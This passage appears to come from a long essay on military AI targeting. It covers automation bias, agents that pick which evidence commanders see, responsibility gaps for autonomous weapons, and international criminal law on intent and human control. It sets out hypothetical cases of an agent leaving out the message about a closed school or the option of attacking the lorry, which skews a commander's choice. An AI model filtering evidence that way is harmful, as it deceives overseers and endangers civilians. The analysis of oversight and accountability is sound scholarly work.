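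Accounts of the school in Minab have the same gap. The public evidence points to an out-of-date record, but does not show how long anyone looked at the target or whether a reviewer had doubts. Even without AI, a person who trusts an old database makes much the same mistake as one who trusts a new algorithm.

### When software chooses what the commander sees

A reviewer can catch a mistake only if there is some sign of it in what she sees. Language-model agents can plan and carry out a search for evidence, and what they show her may contain no such sign. Davidovic argues that a person who reasons over evidence an agent has selected does not exercise judgement in any substantive sense, even if she makes the final decision.

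Davidovic argues that human judgement counts only if it helps explain why an attack hit one target and not another. Suppose a police officer tells a prosecutor that witnesses saw someone like the suspect nearby and that the suspect owns the right kind of gun, but leaves out a video that gives him an alibi. The prosecutor signs the papers and charges an innocent man, but the officer's omission explains the mistake.

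Suppose an agent reads 2,000 items about the drone workshop and shows the commander twelve. It leaves out a message telling parents that a burst pipe has closed the school. She may reason faultlessly from the twelve items and still approve the small munition for eleven in the morning, expecting three deaths, when 20 children will be at home.

The agent could also shape her choice by leaving out an option. Suppose it drops the attack on the lorry because a 50 per cent chance of success looks poor, and offers her only the large bomb and the small munition. She sensibly chooses the small munition. But attacking the lorry was the better choice for anyone who thought destroying the workshop worth fewer than about nine civilian lives. By leaving that option out, the agent has ruled out this view before she could consider it.

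Davidovic traces the problem to four features of agents. They decide for themselves when to seek more data or ask a person, they interpret instructions and evidence, they break a commander's goal into smaller goals, and they keep a memory that changes how they treat later cases. An agent may treat two situations differently because of something it recorded last week, even if they look identical to the operator. She may be unable to tell whether the agent had information she lacked or made a mistake.

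How far armies have adopted language models is uncertain. Davidovic notes that there is no public evidence that Anduril's Lattice is built around one. But in January 2026 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit announced a $100 million prize for software that would let people direct groups of autonomous vehicles in plain language, and she thinks language-model agents are the obvious way to build it.

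One weakness of Davidovic's analogy is that the police officer is a person. Commanders have always relied on staff who choose what to show them, and Ekelhof's estimate that intelligence personnel do most of the work of targeting was about people. If deciding on evidence selected by others leaves little room for judgement, then generals have exercised little judgement for a long time. Davidovic can answer that when people select the evidence, their judgement is part of the explanation. A commander can also ask an analyst what he left out and why, and a team of analysts will notice different things, whereas 20 copies of one model may all miss the same message.

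This is a strong argument against treating the final signature as sufficient, but it does not show that people could never keep enough control over what an agent selects. Davidovic doubts that people could supervise agents in real time, because the volume is too great and any overseer would probably need to be another agent. She thinks a ban is unrealistic and recommends testing people and machines together, and building in some rules that no language model interprets. One such rule might send every sign of children near a target straight to the commander.

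Spot checks would probably miss a single vital item. If an analyst reads 50 of the 1,988 items that the agent left out, she has only a 2.5 per cent chance of finding the message about the school, though she could learn whether the agent often discards useful evidence. A separate search for reasons *not* to attack would be more promising, especially if the person or program doing it had not seen the twelve items the agent selected.

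### What might make reviewers more careful

Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, compare air defence incidents with accidents involving Tesla's Autopilot and Boeing and Airbus aircraft. They conclude that training, design and better processes can all reduce automation bias. The evidence for particular remedies is uneven, and little of it comes from people who select targets.

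Horowitz told Defense One (2026) that the West Point results suggest training could work, but that the cadets' training is probably not typical of the American military. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) reports that two minutes of training significantly reduced overconfidence among national security officials. But overconfidence in one's own judgement is a different fault from trusting a machine too much, and an officer who becomes less sure of herself might defer to the software more.

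Practice with real errors may be more useful than a lecture. Airport security managers sometimes show staff fake images of weapons to keep them alert and measure what they miss. An army could likewise insert known mistakes into a system's recommendations, provided the system withdrew each one before anybody could act on it. A reviewer who sees a planted mistake every week has a reason to keep looking, and her commander learns how many she catches.

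**Forced delay.** In a 2021 experiment, Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested ways to slow people down while an AI helped them choose healthier ingredients for meals. Some participants had to wait for the advice, some had to ask for it, and others had to decide for themselves first. These methods reduced reliance on wrong advice more than adding an explanation did, but participants liked them less, and officers under pressure would probably like them even less.

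Deciding before seeing the machine's advice seems especially valuable, because it gives the reviewer an opinion to compare with that advice. Everyone in the West Point experiment decided first, so their error rates may be lower than those of operators who see the software's answer before looking at the target. Delay alone guarantees very little, since a reviewer can wait without thinking about the decision.

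The cadets switched answers after 8.5 per cent of recommendations from an adviser described as extensively tested, and after 4.6 per cent from one described as still in testing. Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign of well-calibrated trust. The cadets responded reasonably to what they were told, but the researchers had chosen at random whether the advice was right, so the descriptions carried no information about its accuracy in the experiment.

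A confidence figure is useful only if somebody has checked it against how often the software is right. Output marked 90 per cent certain should be correct nine times in ten, in the current war and against an enemy who is trying to fool the software. Kahn and colleagues cite research in which explanations that were too simple or too demanding could increase misplaced trust, particularly among people who knew little about AI. Designs that made people verify the output independently worked better.

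Two reviewers who look at the same screen rarely err independently. If they did, and each missed 20 per cent of the mistakes, only 4 per cent would get past both. In 2000 Skitka, Mosier and colleagues found that two-person crews in a flight simulation were about as prone to automation bias as people working alone. A second officer who sees that a colleague and a computer have both approved a target has two reasons not to object.

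The second reviewer should therefore start from the original video and reports, without knowing what the software recommended or what the first reviewer decided. This might take an hour for each target, which is too long for some unplanned attacks.

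## Who is responsible when a machine selects the target?

Even careful reviewers miss some mistakes, and an autonomous weapon attacks without anyone reviewing the target it selects. Suppose a commander activates a weapon that searches a stretch of road for enemy military vehicles and attacks the ones it finds. In tests, it misidentified vehicles 2 per cent of the time. An hour later it destroys an ambulance, killing two medics and their patient. The programmers had never heard of the road, the testers had reported the error rate, and the commander did not know that an ambulance was coming.

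These deaths may fall into a responsibility gap, where someone ought to be responsible but no person meets the conditions for it. Whether the gap matters depends on why anyone needs to be responsible.

### Why someone has to answer

The philosopher Seumas Miller (2025), in *Lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS)*, distinguishes prospective responsibility, for things people have yet to do, from retrospective responsibility, for things they did or failed to do. A commander who knows before an attack that she will have to answer for whatever the weapon hits has a reason to read the test report and find out who uses the road. She has less reason to do so if she expects everyone to blame the software.

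After the attack, responsibility allows people to blame and punish whoever did wrong, and the victims' families to claim redress. Either can happen without the other. A hospital may owe a patient compensation even though every doctor acted properly, and a soldier who deserves prison may have no money to compensate anyone.

Sparrow's *Killer Robots* (2007) adds that respect for an enemy requires someone to accept responsibility for the decision to kill him. If nobody does, Sparrow argues, we treat the enemy like vermin. The dead man's relatives are also entitled to know who was responsible and why he died.

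### Sparrow's argument by elimination

Sparrow imagines an aircraft, controlled by a sophisticated AI, that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. Nothing has malfunctioned. Perhaps the machine calculated that guarding prisoners would cost too much. If a pilot had done this, a court would try him for a war crime. Sparrow asks whom it should try instead, and rejects each candidate:

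1. An army fights justly only if someone can fairly answer for the deaths it causes.
2. The programmers cannot fairly answer for choices that they could neither predict nor control.
3. The commander cannot either, because her orders did not determine what the machine chose.
4. The machine cannot answer, because nobody can punish it.
5. It is therefore wrong to use such machines in war.

Sparrow's first premise allows for accidents for which nobody is responsible. He objects to weapons that typically make it impossible to hold anyone responsible. He also thinks that the autonomous weapons that existed when he wrote resembled long-range artillery, where the officer who gives the order is responsible for shells that land in the wrong place. His argument is about machines with something like beliefs and values of their own, and the weapon that hit the ambulance may not be such a machine.

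Sparrow gives two reasons for not holding the programmers responsible. If they warned the army that the weapon might attack the wrong targets, whoever deploys it anyway takes over the responsibility. And if the machine learns from experience, its makers eventually have no more control over it than parents have over children who have left home. But a warning shifts responsibility only if the army can use it. A warning that the weapon "may misidentify some vehicles" is much less useful to a commander than a list of the vehicles it confuses. The comparison with parents is also weak because, unlike parents, the makers design the machine for a task, test it and sell it to an army.

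Sparrow's argument is least convincing when it reaches the commander. He thinks that the more a machine chooses its own targets, the less fair it is to hold the commander responsible for its choices. We don't usually reason this way about things that act by themselves. If a man lets a fighting dog off its lead in a playground, the dog chooses which child to bite, but the man is responsible because he released something he couldn't control.

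Sparrow compares the machines to child soldiers, who make real decisions but are too young to be fully responsible for them. In *Just War and Robots' Killings*, Simpson and Müller (2015) use the same comparison to argue against him. The Lord's Resistance Army abducted and armed children in Uganda and neighbouring countries, and Simpson and Müller hold its leader, Joseph Kony, and his adult lieutenants responsible for the killings those children carried out. They contrast this with the case of James Bulger, a British toddler whom two ten-year-old boys murdered in 1993. If the boys' parents could not have foreseen the murder, nobody was fully responsible for it. Kony armed children knowing that they would probably kill, and an army that releases an unpredictable weapon is in a position more like his than like the parents'.

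In *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, the philosopher Nathan Wood (2026) holds that a weapon can extend its user's will even when she can no longer intervene. He describes an anti-tank weapon that can tell tanks from cars but not from farm machinery. An officer who knows this can keep it away from farmland, or use it at night when farmers are at home. If she ignores the danger and the weapon hits a tractor, she is as responsible as somebody who fires a rifle blindly into the air. Wood excludes weapons that keep learning after their release, whose limits would be much harder for an officer to know.

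These replies work when the commander knew the risk or should have known it. If headquarters issued her the weapon with a misleading manual, she may be innocent, and somebody at headquarters is probably to blame. Miller argues that the politicians and commanders who decide to deploy an unpredictable weapon are morally responsible for the harm if they knew, or should have known, how unpredictable it was. Designers, manufacturers and operators with the same information share that responsibility.

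Fewer people dispute Sparrow's claim that the machine itself cannot be held responsible. He argues that punishment must make the offender suffer in a way that could move us to pity or remorse, and that dismantling a robot does not do this. If engineers built a machine that could suffer in that way, sending it to war in place of a soldier would not reduce the harm, because its destruction would matter as much as the soldier's death.

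### Can many people share the responsibility?

Miller describes a drone strike on a man who is burying a bomb. A soldier on the ground reports him, analysts study the drone's video, a commander gives the order and an operator fires. In Miller's view, each of them is responsible for their own part and jointly responsible for the man's death, even if none of them controlled the whole process. The programmers, the testers, the official who bought the weapon and the commander could be jointly responsible for the ambulance in the same way.

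One worry is that if so many people share responsibility, none of them will bear it. Amoroso and Tamburrini list the likely defences: the accused had only a limited role, the system was complex, and nobody could have predicted what it did. But a person isn't less responsible because others are responsible too. If four men push a car off a cliff with somebody inside, each of them is fully responsible for the death. The defences are stronger when each person's contribution was innocent by itself. For example, the programmers may have assumed that the army would use the weapon only in deserts, while the army assumed that the programmers had allowed for its use in towns.

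As a practical remedy, Miller proposes redesigning people's jobs. An army could require a named officer to certify that the tests included every kind of vehicle common in the area, and require the commander to record why she thinks the road is safe. If either neglects this duty, the fault is identifiable. This would close many gaps in responsibility that arise because checking something was nobody's job. It would not help if the officer had no time, no access to the test data and no authority to refuse, because the signature would then not show that anyone had properly checked the tests.

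Miller also suggests that whole units could face criminal liability, with each member punished according to their contribution. He would limit this to members who were at fault, including those who failed to stop or report others. Without that condition, a cook in the unit could be punished for a programmer's mistake.

Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, propose a "blank check", in which a person of sufficiently high standing accepts responsibility for the machine in advance. A general who had signed one would surely ask harder questions before approving the weapon, and the victims' families would know who had accepted responsibility. But volunteering for punishment doesn't make someone guilty, and if the general did everything right, imprisoning him because the machine hit an ambulance would satisfy anger without punishing any wrongdoing. A promise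 to resign, explain the attack in public and secure compensation would be fairer.

### If fewer people die, does a gap matter?

Simpson and Müller accept that nobody would be to blame for some deaths, and argue that we already live with such deaths. A regulator decides how strong a bridge has to be, an engineer builds it to that standard and drivers obey the weight limit. If the bridge falls because one of them failed to do their part, we know whom to blame. But suppose they all do their part and the bridge collapses in a flood that happens once in 300 years. Building for such a flood would have been a waste of money, and nobody is to blame.

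Simpson and Müller call the required reliability a *tolerance level* and apply it to weapons. In their example, it might be permissible to use a robot that attacks one non-combatant for every 100 combatants, and nobody would be blameworthy for those deaths if the regulator, the engineers and the commander had all met their obligations. The victims' families might still be owed compensation. Simpson and Müller require that the weapon expose civilians on the other side to less risk than an all-human army would, and that the risk be as low as the technology allows. A 2 per cent error rate is not enough to show that the ambulance weapon meets either requirement.

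A lower death toll is not enough for Simpson and Müller, who think that precautions must aim at the safety of each person affected. In another example from their paper, 20 million people each have a 1-in-500,000 chance of dying, so 40 deaths are likely. One policy halves everyone's risk, leaving 20 expected deaths. Another nearly eliminates the risk for 19 million people but raises it to 1 in 100,000 for the remaining million, leaving 11. The second policy saves more lives, but only by putting that million in greater danger. A weapon could similarly spare many motorists while making ambulance crews' work more dangerous, perhaps because armoured ambulances look like troop carriers. The crews could then reasonably object even if total deaths fell.

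Simpson and Müller compare the robots to a dam that might burst but leaves the villagers below it safer than they were from natural floods. Unlike the dam's builders, though, an attacking army causes the danger that its robots would reduce. If its war is unjust, it can't defend the robots by saying that its soldiers would have done more harm. If the war is just and the army will attack in any case, the comparison is fair, and wanting someone to convict is a poor reason to use soldiers who would kill more civilians.

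A responsibility gap could also lead to more deaths by making armies careless, because nobody would fear being punished for a mistake. Simpson and Müller want governments to license these weapons only after thorough testing. Licensing would replace some of the care that fear of punishment produces, provided the regulator could in practice refuse a licence to its own country's army.

### The moral crumple zone

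People can also respond to a gap in responsibility by blaming the person closest to the machine. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls such a person a *moral crumple zone*. A car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash, but a human operator may end up protecting the machine's reputation and its makers by taking the blame for a failure. One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing 228 people. Ice blocked the speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected, so the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand at high altitude, which they had rarely practiced because of automation. Much of the public discussion focused on the pilots' mistakes.

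Suppose the weapon on the road had an operator with ten seconds to veto each attack. She sees a blurred shape labelled "military vehicle" and does nothing. After the weapon hits the ambulance, the army can say that a human was supervising. But like Asaro's button-presser, she had neither the time nor the information to do better, and automation bias made her less likely to look for more information. The people who designed her job had much more influence than she did over whether the medics lived.

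Sparrow warned in 2007 that making the commanding officer answer for everything risks punishing her for what she could not control. That risk is a reason to be careful about adding a person to a system mainly so that someone is accountable. But some operators do deserve blame, as this one would have if she had ignored a clear red cross on her screen because she was watching football.

### Intent, knowledge and recklessness

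Criminal guilt usually requires both a harmful act and a guilty state of mind, which lawyers call the mental element. The Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that set up the International Criminal Court (ICC), makes it a war crime to intentionally direct attacks against civilians who are not taking a direct part in hostilities. A separate clause protects medical vehicles and staff that lawfully display an emblem such as the red cross. The crime of disproportionate attack requires someone to intentionally launch an attack knowing that it will cause civilian harm "clearly excessive" in relation to the overall military advantage.

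Unless another provision sets a different standard, Article 30 of the Statute requires "intent and knowledge", as *War Torts* quotes it. A person intends a consequence if she means to cause it or is aware that it will occur in the ordinary course of events; being aware that it *may* occur is not enough.

That seems to exclude both recklessness, which is consciously taking an unjustified risk, and what some legal systems call *dolus eventualis*, where a person foresees possible harm and accepts it. According to Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025), the ICC kept to this strict reading in the Katanga case. Other courts have accepted recklessness. According to *War Torts*, where the law did not specify a mental element, international tribunals often inferred one from the nature of the violation, and held people liable only if they had acted intentionally or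 recklessly. The judges in *Galić* held that someone who recklessly attacks civilians does so wilfully, which is the word Additional Protocol I uses. A commander who recklessly attacks civilians could therefore be guilty under one body of law but not under another.

Allowing convictions for recklessness would not make everyone involved liable. The Asser Institute's *Autonomous weapons and the responsibility gap in the ICC Statute*, a summary of work by the lawyer Marta Bo, says that even *dolus eventualis* might not be enough to convict anyone in most cases where people and machines select targets together. Autonomy changes what the people involved are aware of. An operator must notice a risk to be reckless, and one who trusts the screen may not notice it.

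An army that automated the weighing of harm against advantage could also make its officers harder to convict of launching a disproportionate attack. Under the ICC's Elements of Crimes, which sets out what prosecutors must prove, the accused must have made the value judgement that the harm would be clearly excessive, and the court must assess this in light of the information she had. If software made the comparison and told the commander only that the attack was approved, she may never have made that judgement.

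A supervisor who recognises in time that the target is an ambulance, and deliberately lets the attack continue, may not have committed a crime. Opinio Juris' *Three Individual Criminal Responsibility Gaps with Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022) explains that the Rome Statute punishes conduct, such as directing an attack, while the parallel crimes in Additional Protocol I require a result, such as death or serious injury. Legal systems that treat a failure to act as equivalent to an act appear to do so only for crimes of result. It is therefore uncertain whether the supervisor "directed" an attack, although morally he is hardly better than someone who pulled a trigger.

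### Human mistakes also go unpunished

In October 2015, the crew of a US gunship attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, after mistaking it for a Taliban-held building. They killed at least 42 people. The US military disciplined 16 people but prosecuted no one, on the grounds that the attack was unintentional.

The lawyer Kevin Jon Heller uses mistakes like this to argue that an accountability gap counts against autonomous weapons only if it is larger than the one with human soldiers. Bo (2025), in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, replies that we should not accept the existing gap as inevitable. She also doubts that anyone can cleanly compare the two gaps, because mistakes increasingly arise from people and machines working together. For example, the Patriot crew who shot down the British Tornado relied on a faulty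 classification by a system they had been trained to trust.

Bo is right that asking whether the machine or the human made the mistake would often be pointless. But an army can still compare units that use a system with units that don't, and count the wrongful deaths for which nobody is held responsible. Heller's point holds to that extent, but his comparison doesn't show that the law is good enough, because the families in Kunduz had as strong a claim to an answer as the family of the patient in the ambulance.

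### Command responsibility

Under the rule of command responsibility, commanders answer for subordinates' crimes that they failed to prevent or punish. This seems to avoid the problem of intent, because under the Rome Statute it is enough that a military commander should have known about the crimes, which is a much lower standard.

However, command responsibility requires somebody else to have committed a crime. A machine has no guilty mind, so when it destroys an ambulance it commits no crime that the commander could have failed to prevent. She also can't punish the machine. Devitt may be right that command responsibility is a useful model for thinking about machines, but a court would have to greatly stretch the existing rule to treat a weapon as a subordinate.

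Command responsibility still applies to people who use the weapon. If a captain keeps releasing it outside a hospital because he wants to hit ambulances, a colonel who finds out and does nothing can be guilty too. If the captain is only careless, he has probably committed no war crime, so the colonel probably isn't guilty either. States could close this gap by making it an offence under their own law to release an autonomous weapon without checking its known limits. Prosecutors would then have to prove only that the officer skipped the check, not that she wanted anyone to die.

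### The state's responsibility

A state is responsible when its armed forces break international law, even if no individual is guilty of a crime. The commander's decision to activate the weapon counts as an act of the state, so a government can't excuse itself by saying the machine picked the target. Additional Protocol I also makes a party that violates its rules liable to pay compensation if the case demands it.

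Responsibility still requires a violation, and states disagree about whether an accident is one. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *Retaining Human Responsibility in Development and Use of AWS* (2022) contrasts two positions. The United States holds that unintended harm from an accident or malfunction does not in itself violate international humanitarian law. Switzerland says that states remain legally responsible for unlawful acts and harm that their autonomous weapons cause, including through malfunctions. The two positions may be closer than they sound, since Switzerland also refers to unlawful acts, but the American one makes it much easier for a government to avoid responsibility by calling a death an accident.

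Much then depends on how much care the state's officers had to take. Some experts SIPRI cites would apply the reasonable commander standard, though others dispute it. SIPRI adds that the care required depends on the target. An attacker might rely more on automated information to verify a military base than a bridge or building that is a target only because of its location or use. Verifying a lorry that carries ammunition one day and vegetables the next also seems to require more care.

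A state can also break the law before an attack, by failing to train its forces or, if it has joined the Protocol, by failing to review a new weapon's legality. These duties matter because the worst mistakes may be made in an office years before the attack. But SIPRI finds no clear measure of what counts as a failure, and few if any agreed standards for a weapons review. A victim's family would usually struggle to enforce any of this, since one country's courts rarely hear claims about another country's military operations. The family may have to rely on its own government to take up the case, or on the attacking state's goodwill.

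### Who is responsible for the ambulance?

The answer depends partly on what the 2 per cent means. Suppose testers drove 1,000 civilian vehicles past the weapon and it mistook 20 for military ones. Suppose also that it recognises nine in ten military vehicles. On a road used by 500 civilian and ten military vehicles a day, it will attack an average of ten civilian vehicles and nine military ones a day. On a desert track used by five civilian and ten military vehicles a day, it will still attack an average of nine military vehicles a day, but only one civilian vehicle every ten days. A commander who thinks that 2 per cent means two wrong attacks in every 100 could badly underestimate the danger to civilians on the busy road, where on average ten of every 19 attacks would be on civilian vehicles.

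No programmer can remove every error, so errors alone do not make her blameworthy. She is to blame if she knew of a cheap way to recognise a red cross and left it out, or if she hid a fault from the army. She would be guilty of a war crime only in very unusual circumstances, such as if she designed the weapon to attack ambulances.

**The tester.** An average error rate can hide a much higher rate for one type of vehicle. If only five of the 1,000 vehicles were ambulances and the weapon misidentified four of them, the overall rate would still be 2 per cent, but the rate for ambulances would be 80 per cent. A tester who noticed this and reported only the average would bear much of the responsibility for the three deaths. If he reported the ambulance rate prominently and a senior officer approved the weapon anyway, that officer would bear most of the responsibility.

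**The commander.** Her responsibility depends mostly on what she knew when she activated the weapon.

| What she knew | Moral responsibility | Probable position under the Rome Statute |
|---|---|---|
| The next vehicle was an ambulance, and the weapon would attack it | Deliberate killing | War crime |
| Ambulances passed every hour, and the weapon attacked 80 per cent of them | Nearly as bad | War crime, if the court finds she was aware that the weapon would hit one in the ordinary course of events |
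| The error rate was 2 per cent and the road was busy with civilians | Reckless | Uncertain, and harder to prove the fewer civilian vehicles she expected |
| Nothing about the error rate, because she had not read the report | Negligent | No war crime, though her own army could discipline her |
| The error rate was 2 per cent, and two days of surveillance had shown no civilian traffic | Perhaps none | No war crime |
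| The error rate was 0.02 per cent, according to a manufacturer who had lied | None, if she had no reason to doubt it | No war crime by her |

An officer who never reads the report is in a better legal position than one who reads it and takes the risk, so officers have an incentive not to read it. An army can correct this by making them sign that they have read the report. Even then, a 2 per cent error rate is hard to judge without a standard to compare it with, and Bo notes that states have not agreed how much error to tolerate.

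Repetition makes the judgement harder. One mission on the desert track has about a 10 per cent chance of hitting a civilian vehicle, so no commander can say that it will happen. If the army runs 50 such missions, the chance of at least one such hit is over 99 per cent, so headquarters knows that the weapon will almost certainly hit civilians. The same is true of artillery, and courts don't convict generals because one shell in thousands went astray. But headquarters chose to run all 50 missions, so it must be able to show that the weapon puts civilians, including ambulance crews, in less danger than the alternatives would.

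**The state.** The government can hardly call the attack on the ambulance an unforeseeable malfunction, because the weapon performed as its tests had predicted. Releasing it on the busy road very likely breached the duty to take feasible precautions, and the state owes compensation even if a court acquits everybody. Releasing it on the desert track may not have been a breach, but a decent government would still pay, because it chose to impose a risk that the patient's family had not chosen. If the money came out of the weapons programme's budget, its officials would have a reason to find out why the weapon mistook an ambulance for a military vehicle.

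## Can the weighing be done before the weapon is switched on?

The commander whose weapon destroyed an ambulance made her decision an hour before the strike, and nobody made a further decision after that. She can have deliberated about that strike only if a person can weigh an attack before knowing what it will hit.

In a slightly easier case, enemy tanks will probably cross an area of open farmland this afternoon, and local people drive through it on a gravel road. A commander has several loitering munitions, which circle over an area until their sensors match something below to a type of target, and then dive on it. She sets them to attack tanks on the farmland from noon, switches them on and turns to other work. She had time to think and could have decided not to use them, but she had no information about any particular tank or about who would be driving past it.

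### Deciding about a tank that nobody has seen

The law requires a reasonable human assessment somewhere in the decision cycle, according to *So Man Created Robot in His Own Image*, an article on autonomous weapons and the law of armed conflict. Where in the cycle that assessment must occur is an open question.

Some people think the assessment can come before activation. A guest post on the ICRC's law and policy blog, which does not represent the ICRC's position, points out that people write the software that runs an autonomous weapon. An army that uses one therefore chooses between a human decision made "live" and a process that humans defined earlier. On this view, the commander has made a broad decision about all the tanks on the farmland, and the software applies it to each one. According to Amoroso and Tamburrini, the Dutch government has taken a similar position, holding that commanders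 can exercise enough control while they plan.

Opponents reply that judgments about proportionality and doubt depend on the facts of each strike. A commander who switches the weapon on at noon can't weigh the harm to a family that will drive past a tank at four, and she can't apply the rule on doubt to somebody she never sees.

Both arguments lead to implausible conclusions when taken to their limits. If a process that people designed earlier were always enough, a mine laid thirty years ago would still be carrying out a human decision when a child stepped on it. The blog post doesn't go that far, and accepts that an attacker's legal duties sometimes require direct human involvement. Under the second argument, if attackers had to know the facts at the moment of impact, they could not use long-range artillery, because a shell may spend a minute or more in the air. Wood makes this point about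 artillery, anti-tank mines and missiles that steer themselves after launch.

Some delay between the judgement and the strike must therefore be acceptable. A sensible test is whether the commander would have changed her mind if she had looked again just before the strike. For a shell fired at an occupied trench, the answer is nearly always no. The answer is less certain for a munition that has circled for hours and strikes a place she did not choose.

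Weapons that learn are harder to judge in advance. One reader of the blog post could not see how programmers would still control a weapon after it had learned something they did not anticipate. The author replied that developers would have to constrain what the weapon could learn, but left open whether each new behaviour would need a new legal review. If the munitions could learn in the air, they might behave differently by four o'clock than they did when the commander approved them at noon.

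### How many attacks is that?

The rules of distinction and proportionality apply to an "attack", and Article 36 demanded human control over each individual attack. When a weapon strikes several targets, somebody has to decide where one attack ends and the next begins. The lawyer Jonathan Kwik addresses this question in *The Scope of an Autonomous Attack* (2024), and the Asser Institute's *Balancing military and humanitarian interests* (2024) describes his example. At noon a commander activates an autonomous weapon against a tank platoon, and it fires seven shots at four tanks. At three o'clock she uses the same weapon against four tanks guarding a city's main routes, and it fires six shots.

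| What counts as one attack | Number of attacks |
|---|---|
| Each shot | 13 |
| Each target | 8 |
| Strikes close together in time and space (Kwik) | 5 |
| Each activation | 2 |

Kwik's five presumably consist of one attack on the platoon, whose tanks were together, and four on the tanks guarding separate routes.

Kwik rejects both the view that every shot is an attack and the view that every activation is one attack. Under the first view, a person would have to judge every shot, so nobody could use an autonomous weapon at all. Wood adds that this view would also cause trouble for non-autonomous weapons, such as those that scatter several warheads over an area, and that an "attack" in law can be a larger concerted effort. Under the second view, a single judgement could cover a week of strikes across a province.

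The choice affects what the commander may do as well as how often she must think. Suppose the munitions will find eight tanks, seven in empty fields and one beside a farmhouse, where a strike would probably kill three civilians. If destroying one tank does not justify three civilian deaths, the strike beside the farmhouse is unlawful when considered alone. But if all eight strikes count as one attack, the three deaths are weighed against all eight tanks and may not look excessive.

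She would still have to leave out the tank by the farmhouse if that were feasible, because the duty to minimise civilian harm applies even when the total harm is acceptable. But she can only do that if she knows where the tank is. A commander who weighs only the total at noon may never find out that nearly all the harm comes from one strike.

Kwik's middle course also determines how often a commander must verify targets and consider cancelling. With five attacks, she has to do so for each of the four city routes, whereas with two she could treat the routes together. This seems right, because each route has its own traffic and its own neighbours, while the tanks of a platoon usually share a field. But nobody has settled how many minutes or metres apart two strikes must be to count as separate attacks, and Kwik thinks it depends on the context. Asking whether the same facts justify both strikes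 is better than looking for a distance that works everywhere.

### What would count as control over the munitions?

Suppose that at twenty past two, one of the tanks on the farmland breaks down. Its crew climb out and stand beside it with their hands up, because they have seen a drone overhead. The tank is still a military objective, but the law now protects the crew. Models of human control over weapons differ in what they require of the commander here.

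In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for meaningful human control, which Wood quotes and disputes. *Tracking* requires a system to respond to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances. *Tracing* requires at least one person involved to have a proper moral understanding of what the system does. The philosophers concluded that autonomous weapons are likely to fail the tracking condition, because they can't follow the reasoning that international law requires or adjust to morally relevant changes around them. A munition that dives on the broken-down tank fails tracking for these reasons. The commander may satisfy tracing if she knows that the munition can't recognise surrender, but her knowledge doesn't protect the crew.

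Wood replies that we control many things that do not track our reasons. His example is an office thermostat set to 72°F. If he expects a visitor whom a cold room could make ill, the thermostat won't adjust for that, but he still controls it and is at fault if he forgets to turn it up. He adds that international law does not require a weapon to track reasons.

He is right about the weapon, since bullets don't track reasons either. But a visitor could fall ill in a room that is, in his sense, under control, so control in that sense doesn't show that anyone has weighed what matters. The tracking condition is more useful when applied to the weapon, the limits on it and the people involved, taken together. If a soldier watching the drone's video can call off the munition when the crew surrender, the whole arrangement responds to the commander's reasons even though the munition does not.

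For Wood, the question is whether a weapon system extends its user's will. If a soldier wants to destroy every armoured vehicle in a grid square, and knows the weapon well enough to foresee what it will do there, every strike on such a vehicle carries out the soldier's decision. Wood borrows Sean Welsh's distinction between the "policy loop", in which people set the rules, and the "firing loop", in which the weapon applies them. He thinks people need to be in the policy loop but not the firing loop. On this view, the deaths of the surrendering crew are a risk the commander took at noon, much as a soldier who throws a grenade into a building takes the risk that civilians are inside.

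He contrasts this with systems to which people offload their will, mainly decision-support software. An officer who sees the software's recommendation first and defers to it may have less control than the commander of the munitions, even though only the officer approves each target. This is a useful reminder that having a person at the last step does not always improve the decision.

But people can offload their will before the weapon is switched on as easily as afterwards. If software proposes the area, the target type and the hours, and the commander just clicks "accept", her munitions carry out a plan that nobody has really weighed. Wood could exclude this case, because he requires users to be competent and to consider the context in advance. But the distinction then depends on how people use the system, which an army can't establish by inspecting the weapon.

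Devitt proposes an "advance control directive", a document that would make commanders do the weighing properly in advance. She models it on the advance care directive, in which patients record the treatments they would refuse if they became too ill to say so. The commander would work through the mission in simulation with lawyers, engineers and other experts. They would slow down events that are too fast for people to follow and speed up those so slow that people stop paying attention.

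The resulting directive would describe the weapon and its weaknesses, the terrain and weather it needs, the missions it may carry out, the rules that apply, and the commander's goals and attitude to risk. It would also specify who is responsible for what, the safety procedures, how to retrieve a damaged weapon, and the records to keep for later review. To protect crews who surrender, the planners might instruct the munitions to ignore any tank that has stood still for a minute, though this would also spare tanks that have only stopped to refuel.

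Devitt herself reports extensive evidence that advance care directives have little connection with the outcomes that matter. Patients' conditions change rapidly near the end of life, and it is very hard to discuss every possibility beforehand. She answers that people can limit a machine to a few functions, and that it won't depart from the agreement. This makes the weapon more predictable, but the tanks, traffic and weather on the farmland will still change. In medicine, someone at the bedside also reads the directive and applies it to the patient, but nobody can do this for a munition that is out of contact. The people on the gravel road, unlike patients who sign their own directives, have not agreed to anything.

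Devitt presents her directive as part of "meaningful human command", and Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) use the same name for a broader proposal. They object that the term "control" implies machines with little autonomy and officers who micro-manage them. They base their proposal on mission command, NATO's adopted command philosophy. A commander states the purpose, the acceptable risk and the desired outcome, and her subordinates work out how to achieve it. For example, she might order the machines at noon to keep the tanks away from a bridge until dark, with very little risk to local traffic.

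Mission command relies on trust and shared understanding. A lieutenant with this order would see that a crew with their hands up no longer threaten the bridge, even though nobody wrote that down. Hepworth and colleagues acknowledge part of the difficulty when they answer "Yes and No" to whether machines can meet several principles of mission command. A machine with the lieutenant's freedom but not the lieutenant's understanding can carry out more kinds of strike that the commander never considered. Their proposal may suit a robot that delivers supplies, but it's the least convincing of these models for decisions to attack.

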